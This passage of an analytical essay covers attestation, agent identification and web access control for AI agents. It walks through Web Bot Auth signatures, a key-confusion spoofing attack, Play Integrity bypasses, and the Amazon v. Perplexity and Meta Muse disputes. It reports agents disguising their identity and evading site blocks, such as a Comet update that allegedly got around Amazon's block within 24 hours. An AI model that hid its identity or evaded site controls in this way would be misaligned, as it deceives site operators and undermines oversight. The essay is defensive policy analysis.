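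Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher, was more worried about competition. He imagined a law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients. The firm would need each client's permission to switch to a rival word processor, so it would probably keep its current one and pay more. He also feared remote censorship, and thought whoever controlled the infrastructure would gain enormous power.

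Some critics proposed an owner override, which would let someone physically present at a machine make it report that it was running whatever software they chose. Members of the Trusted Computing Group refused to build it. Supporters of the technology argued that nobody could trust a remote computer if its owner could falsify its reports.

The Trusted Computing Group now argues for attestation mostly by pointing to cloud computing, where customers use machines they don't own. Attestation lets them check what software those machines run instead of relying on the operator's word. On this view, it protects customers' privacy and makes powerful companies more accountable to the people who depend on them.

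The registry example supports the defenders. The contractor owns the server, but the records are about patients who have never heard of the contractor. Those patients benefit if the contractor can't secretly control the server. An owner override would remove this protection, because the contractor could run version 4 and report version 3.

Suppose a patient wants an open model on her own laptop to read her pathology report, but the hospital admits only three commercial assistants, all on a list maintained by its software supplier. The critics are right in this case, because the data is about her, the computer is hers, and the list protects the supplier's partners more than it protects her. She may also lose some privacy, since a quote that identifies her laptop's chip would let the hospital and others link her requests. The Trusted Computing Group's specifications include a way for a chip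 to sign anonymously as a member of a group of genuine chips, but this conflicts with fixes for stolen keys that depend on knowing exactly which chip signed.

Anderson's law firm example has a close parallel here. If an AI company has to get its software approved by a thousand data holders, a newcomer with a better model may never succeed. A shared audit would help, but it favours large vendors because they can spread the cost over more customers. A $200,000 audit costs $200 per customer for a company with 1,000 customers and $50,000 per customer for a company with four.

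Publishers of open models could be shut out of the government market altogether. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's objection that GSA's draft would impose duties on publishers who have no contract with the government and never see its data. These publishers couldn't fulfil the duties, so agencies couldn't buy products based on their models. Palantir objected to the alternative of holding the platform provider responsible for a model it doesn't control. More than 230 companies signed a letter in July defending open-weight models and arguing that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made a similar appeal to lawmakers on 2 December. These companies have an obvious commercial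 interest, but the problem Nvidia describes is real. An allowlist of hashes would avoid it, because an auditor can examine public weights without the publisher's help.

Governments can also exclude a developer for reasons unrelated to the safety of its software. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* describes how the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not agree to demands about how the department could use its product. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. If every hospital and bank had used the government's approved list, that one decision might have blocked Anthropic's models from all of their systems.

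Secrecy makes such power harder to contest. In October, the Trump administration had still not released its framework for AI models, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. GSA's draft is better in one respect, since it would require the government to disclose its reasons for terminating a contract over a model's bias, though not the tests it used.

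Each data holder can decide which software to accept, so attestation doesn't require a central list. The danger the critics describe grows when thousands of data holders copy one list because they can't afford to examine software themselves. Several competing auditors, published criteria and a way to appeal would reduce that danger. A law could also guarantee patients access to their own records with software of their choice.

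### Depending on a few chip makers

Data holders can choose among auditors much more easily than among chip makers. Most of the systems described so far depend on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, all American companies. A new chip maker would need years to design a comparable processor, and verifiers would then have to add its root key before they could rely on its quotes.

GSA's draft shows why other countries might object. One criterion is that no foreign government can compel the disclosure of government data or of details that could compromise the model's security. If a French ministry applied the same test to attestation hardware, all three companies might fail because they are subject to American law. France could write its own list of approved software and still depend on an American company to certify the chips that enforce it.

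The dependence also gives the American government a possible means of pressure. If it ordered Intel to stop serving a country, verifiers there would be working from expired security lists within a month, and Intel would not certify any new machines. Verifiers could accept the old lists, but they would miss flaws found later.

A country could reduce the risk by accepting chips from several makers, or by requiring two servers with different makers' chips to stage the same reports and compare the results. The second method catches a wrong answer if only one maker's chips are compromised, but it exposes the records to both makers' chips. Building chips at home would solve the problem only for domestic data holders, since foreign ones would have to trust the new maker and its government.

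Countries may not accept each other's software approvals either. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the European, American and Chinese approaches to AI governance as fundamentally incompatible. An auditor in Beijing can check a measurement published by an auditor in Paris, because the same software produces the same hash in both places. But each country will want to decide for itself whether that software may legally read patients' records. A company that serves both an American agency and a Chinese hospital may end up running two sets of servers, each with chips and models that the other customer refuses to accept.

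## Can it work where AI operators do not cooperate?

The registry can enforce its rule without AI companies' cooperation. It can refuse every request that arrives without a valid quote, so a company that won't prove what it is running gets no records. This works in any closed setting, where the data holder knows in advance who should have access and can refuse everyone else.

Most websites can't turn away every visitor who lacks a quote. Suppose the registry also runs a portal where patients log in to read their own reports, and it wants to keep untested AI agents out. The patients have no quotes either, but the registry has to let them in, even if they use old phones, library computers or unfamiliar browsers.

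Suppose the portal gets 10,000 logins in one day: 9,000 from patients, 600 from agents that identify themselves, and 400 from agents that don't. The 600 proofs don't help the registry sort the other 9,400 logins. It could try a behavioural detector that catches 90% of hidden agents and wrongly flags 1% of patients. The detector would flag 360 agents and 90 patients. If 300 of the hidden agents then started to identify themselves, it would flag 90 agents and 90 patients, so half of its flags would be wrong. Each flag becomes less reliable as more agents identify themselves, because hidden agents make up a smaller share of the remaining logins.

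NIST's agent identity project starts with enterprises, an easier setting because organisations have more control over agents and can see more of what they do. Booth and colleagues suggest three uses: office work, security analysis and software development. The first phase leaves out untrusted outside agents, though later phases could cover public-facing agents and those that work for individuals.

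### Why an agent in a browser looks like its user

When a patient logs in, the portal gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of secret data that the browser sends back with each later request so that the portal can recognise her. An AI agent built into the browser can use the same cookie.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains how such browsers work. A program called a harness connects the browser to a model, which usually runs on the model provider's servers. The harness sends the model the page's contents, the model replies with an instruction such as "click the second link", and the browser carries it out. The website receives an ordinary request from the patient's computer, with her cookie attached. The model's provider never has to contact the website or see her password.

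Logging in therefore identifies the patient but not what is operating her browser. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that on services that require a login, an agent's actions are attributable to the user by default. This means somebody can answer for what the agent did, but it doesn't help a site treat the agent differently from the person.

Browsers send a label, called the User-Agent string, that is supposed to name the software. It is no better evidence than the label "version 3" on a request to the registry. Chrome's string also contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", because websites used to withhold features from browsers they didn't recognise. Vivaldi, a smaller browser built on the same code as Chrome, mostly sends Chrome's string for the same reason. An agent that sends another browser's string is doing what ordinary browsers have long done.

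A site can look for other signs, such as very regular timing, but an agent's developer can change those too. In August 2025, Amazon tried to block Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around the block (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed Comet's identifier to do so.

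Closed settings can have the same gap. If the registry's epidemiologist can read records in an ordinary browser, an agent in that browser can read them too, whatever the registry requires of its contractor. The registry can prevent this by controlling which software runs on its staff's computers, but it cannot control what runs on patients' computers.

### Signed web requests

Agents that want websites to recognise them need something better than a text label. The Internet Engineering Task Force has a working group, Web Bot Auth, for this purpose. Its draft protocol, which Meunier and Major (2026) describe in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, has agents sign their web requests:

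1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address, for example on its own domain.
2. The agent adds that address to each request. It signs the address together with the name of the website it is contacting, the time of signing and an expiry time, which should be no more than 24 hours later.
3. The website fetches the public key from the address, unless it already has it, and checks the signature.
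4. The website applies its own policy to the address. It may admit the agent, limit its speed or refuse it.

The minimum signature covers only the website's name, not the page requested, so anyone who intercepts a signed request could reuse the signature for a different page on the same site until it expires. An agent can limit this reuse by also signing the page's path and the type of request. To protect any data it uploads, it must also include and sign a hash of that data.

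A flawed check can let one agent pass as another. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at evil.example and sends the portal a signed request that gives that address, so the portal stores the key. The attacker then signs a new request with the same key but gives the address goodbot.example. If the portal looks up keys without checking which address each came from, it will accept the signature and attribute the attacker's actions to Goodbot. Goodbot's operator can't detect or stop this, because the portal never contacts goodbot.example. The draft therefore requires websites to store each key together with its address.

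A valid signature proves only that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. If the address belongs to a well-known AI company, the portal can reasonably infer that the company operates the agent or has authorised someone who does. But Meunier and Major state that the signature itself doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone has authorised the request.

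It also doesn't identify the model, so a company could replace version 3 with version 4 and keep signing with the same key. The draft lets agents sign extra information, which could include a verifier's result showing which weights the agent runs, but it defines no format for this. The portal would also have to confirm that the signing key belonged to the attested software, as the registry does for its TLS connections.

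The protocol also does not try to catch agents that hide. An operator whose address gets a bad reputation can abandon it and set up another, and an agent can omit its signature. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognise their agents from one visit to the next. It works well for that, and a site no longer needs to exchange a secret with each operator beforehand.

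The protocol isn't a standard yet. The working group's draft dates from September 2026 and will expire in March 2027 unless the group revises or replaces it. It replaced an individual draft by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google. The current draft allows for deployments that still use an older format, which shows that some agents already sign their requests, but not how many do or how many sites check the signatures.

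### Requiring proof from every device

If honest agents' signatures can't help a site detect the other agents, the site might demand proof from every visitor, including people. In 2023, Google proposed a way to do this for browsers, called Web Environment Integrity. A website would ask the browser for a signed statement about the device and software it was running on. The browser would get the statement from an attester, such as the maker of the operating system, and pass it to the website, which would decide whether to trust the visitor.

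The proposal acknowledged that websites might use it to shut out unusual browsers. It discussed a "holdback", in which browsers would deliberately withhold the statement on some visits. If browsers withheld it on 5% of visits, a shop that refused everyone without one would lose 5% of its genuine customers, which few shops would accept. The shop could still use the statements to estimate how much of its traffic was fake. But a site that has to admit visitors without a statement can't keep a determined agent out, so the holdback would have removed the ability to block agents, which the registry's portal needs.

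Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed the proposal, as did many developers. The main objection, as Educated Guesswork explains, is that such mechanisms let sites prevent people from running software of their choice. A site that requires an approved browser could refuse one that blocks advertisements, or one that a blind person has adapted to read pages aloud. The essay, written by someone who used to work at Mozilla, argues that the browser is the user's agent and that the user should have the final say over how a page appears. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower check for web content inside Android apps.

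Phones already have checks of this kind. An app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check that it is running on a genuine Android phone with approved system software, and Apple offers a similar service called App Attest. A bank may block its app on phones that fail the check. Banks accept excluding some customers from the app because nearly everyone's phone passes, and the rest can use a branch or a website.

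The objections resemble those to Google's browser proposal. An owner who replaces Android with a more secure alternative can fail the check, while a phone that has missed years of security updates may pass. App developers also come to depend on Google and Apple, which both sell competing products, to judge which systems are acceptable.

The checks stop casual tampering and make it more expensive to run large numbers of fake phones. But hobbyists with modified phones have repeatedly found ways to pass Google's checks, in some cases with signing keys that leaked from genuine devices. Google has revoked leaked keys and asked for stronger evidence from the hardware, and the hobbyists have looked for new ways to pass. They mostly wanted to use their own banking apps, and someone with a financial motive would presumably try harder.

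Even a perfect check of a device's software wouldn't establish that a person is in charge. An agent can operate an unmodified phone through its accessibility features, which let disabled people control the phone with other software, or it can tell its user what to tap. A site could ban these features, but that would shut out the people who need them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A site that can't identify agents technically may turn to the courts, as Amazon did in the most prominent case so far. Amazon (2025) demanded in an October 2025 letter that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. It sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the appeals court suspended the injunction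 and then overturned it on 4 August.

The federal law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit reasoned that Comet's assistant is a tool and not a person, so the court had to decide who was using it to enter Amazon's computers. The panel concluded that the customer was. Perplexity receives screenshots from the customer's browser and sends back instructions, but its own servers never contact Amazon's. The panel also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for asking an agent to shop for them.

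Amazon had argued that the customer couldn't be the only one accessing the site, because the shopping would stop if the connection to Perplexity were cut. Educated Guesswork replies that this is an accident of how Perplexity built the product. A company could ship a smaller model that runs on the customer's own computer, and the agent would keep working without a connection to the company. The essay also raises a difficulty for Perplexity's side, which is that a browser's maker could send its own commands through customers' browsers without any request from them, and the traffic would still come from their computers.

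Smith limits the ruling to the evidence before the panel and says that a company might control its agent enough to count as gaining entry. In an earlier case, the same court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The Perplexity opinion distinguishes that case partly because the judges in it assumed without discussion that Power Ventures had "accessed" Facebook.

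Amazon asked the full court to review the decision, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Other federal appeals courts could therefore still decide differently.

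None of this gives customers a right to use an agent on any website. The opinion states that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service and leaves open whether Perplexity might be liable for its agent's actions under other laws.

Amazon has since moved in that direction. It began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, on 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both steps rely on contract law. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see people's passwords, and it declined Amazon's request to exclude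 the store from Muse.

Amazon evidently found a way to recognise Muse without its operator's cooperation, so hidden agents can sometimes be detected. Detection is easiest for a popular product from a large company, because its many copies all behave alike.

Unlike technical checks, the law can deter a company that would rather not defend a lawsuit, and it can bring out evidence that a website can't observe for itself. For example, Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. But Amazon's conditions of use primarily bind its customers, and suing them individually would drive customers away. Amazon can instead close their accounts, if it can tell which customers used an agent.

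Stronger laws would also restrict people whom few would want to stop, such as journalists and researchers. They study online platforms with automated tools, often through accounts that volunteers lend them, which is why the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief in the case. A ban on unapproved software in users' accounts could let a platform decide who may investigate it.

Legal action is most useful to the registry against its contractor, where the registry needs it least. The contractor has signed a contract, has assets and can be sued for running version 4. A patient who lets an agent read her own report has probably broken the portal's terms at most, and the registry seems unlikely to gain much by suing her.

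### When is it worth identifying an agent?

An operator will identify its agent if doing so gets the agent better treatment than hiding would. Suppose each completed purchase earns the operator 10 cents, and an unidentified agent gets through 90% of the time, which is worth 9 cents per attempt. If a shop admits only half of the agents that identify themselves, identifying the agent is worth 5 cents per attempt. To give the operator a reason to do it, the shop would have to add more than 8 cents of value to each successful visit, perhaps through faster service. If the shop admitted every identified agent, no extra reward would be necessary.

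In general, with V the value of a visit, b the bonus for identified agents, s the chance that the site admits an identified agent and u the chance that an unidentified one gets in, the operator gains from identifying itself when

s × (V + b) > u × V

A site can raise s by admitting more identified agents, raise b by giving them privileges, or lower u by getting better at catching unidentified ones. Lowering u is hardest on the open web, because stricter checks also catch human visitors.

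Amazon's conduct shows why operators might expect a low s. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon blocked several of OpenAI's automated visitors by name, including the one ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. Such rules work only on visitors that identify themselves. The Perplexity dispute also centred on an identifier that would have let Amazon block Comet. Amazon also sells its own AI agents and earns money from sponsored products, which a customer's agent can ignore. An operator has little reason to identify its agent if it expects a competitor to block it.

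Amazon's case for openness is still reasonable. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The registry has a better reason than Amazon to ask for openness, since a hijacked agent could expose a patient's diagnosis. A site would persuade operators by publishing a rule that states which agents it admits and why it refuses others, because operators could then predict the result of being honest.

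The success of privileges also depends on how many sites and operators take part. Chan and colleagues observe that IDs for agents are useful only if other parties recognise them. Few sites will build faster access for identified agents while hardly any agents use it, and few operators will sign requests while hardly any sites check the signatures. A large site, or a company that handles traffic for many sites, could break this deadlock by offering the privileges first.

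| Operator | What it gains by identifying its agent | What it risks | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company with business customers | Reliable access, fewer disputes | Refusal by competitors | Identify, where sites treat it fairly |
| Start-up whose agent competes with the site | Little | Refusal by name | Hide, or go to court |
| Data scraper that sells copies of the site | Almost nothing | Its whole business | Hide |
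| Criminal with stolen passwords | Nothing | Arrest | Hide |
| Private person running their own agent | Convenience | Loss of privacy | Whatever their software does by default |

Some scrapers do not cooperate with the sites they copy. Google and Reddit are suing SerpAPI, a company that sells data from search engines. According to allegations quoted by Educated Guesswork, it advises customers to send false User-Agent strings and route requests through other addresses so that they look like ordinary visitors. Offering faster access for verified software would not persuade such a business to cooperate, because the site objects to the copying itself.

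The registry's portal could encourage AI operators to cooperate by offering better access to agents that attest to their software. A patient could authorise such an agent to fetch her report in a machine-readable format, using a read-only access token that expires after a day. The agent would no longer need her password or have to click through pages designed for people. She would also be safer, because a hijacked agent couldn't change her contact details or consent settings. Patients could still read their reports in any browser without attestation. Agents that didn't attest could use the same pages, though this would be slower and clumsier.

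### Openly downloadable models on private hardware

Every remedy so far puts pressure on a company. Web Bot Auth depends on the operator wanting a reputation, a lawsuit requires a defendant, and privileges work best on a business that makes many visits. Somebody who downloads an open model and runs it at home may meet none of these conditions. The model's developer doesn't know the copy exists, no provider has logs of what it did, and the owner can alter the weights or the program that runs them.

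Such an owner may be unable to prove what they are running even if they want to. TDX and SEV-SNP are features of server processors, and most home computers have no equivalent way to isolate a whole virtual machine. An honest enthusiast could rent an attested server, but then the model would no longer be on private hardware. A rule that requires a hardware quote therefore excludes honest enthusiasts who run models at home, as well as criminals.

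In a closed setting, an open model run on a home computer causes no problem for the registry, because the registry refuses any computer without a valid attestation quote. Open models are much harder to govern on the portal, where an agent run at home connects as a patient using a browser.

The registry can still limit what any visitor can do, whether person or machine. Suppose its public website offers 60,000 statistical tables and allows each account 20 an hour. An agent with one account would need 125 days to copy them all, but somebody with 1,000 accounts would need only three hours. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the registry prevents fake accounts. Checking each new user's identity would make extra accounts harder to create, but it would also end anonymous reading of public statistics, which seems a poor trade.

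The portal is in a better position because each account opens only one patient's reports, so an agent would need 300,000 stolen passwords to get 300,000 patients' histories. The registry can also require a fresh confirmation on the patient's phone before anyone changes her details or sends her report elsewhere. These limits work without identifying the AI, so an agent run from someone's home can't avoid them by hiding what it is.

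Software checks at a patient portal don't control which AI ultimately reads a patient's report. The patient can log in herself, download the report, disconnect her computer from the internet and give the file to any model she likes. The portal would correctly record a normal visit by a person.
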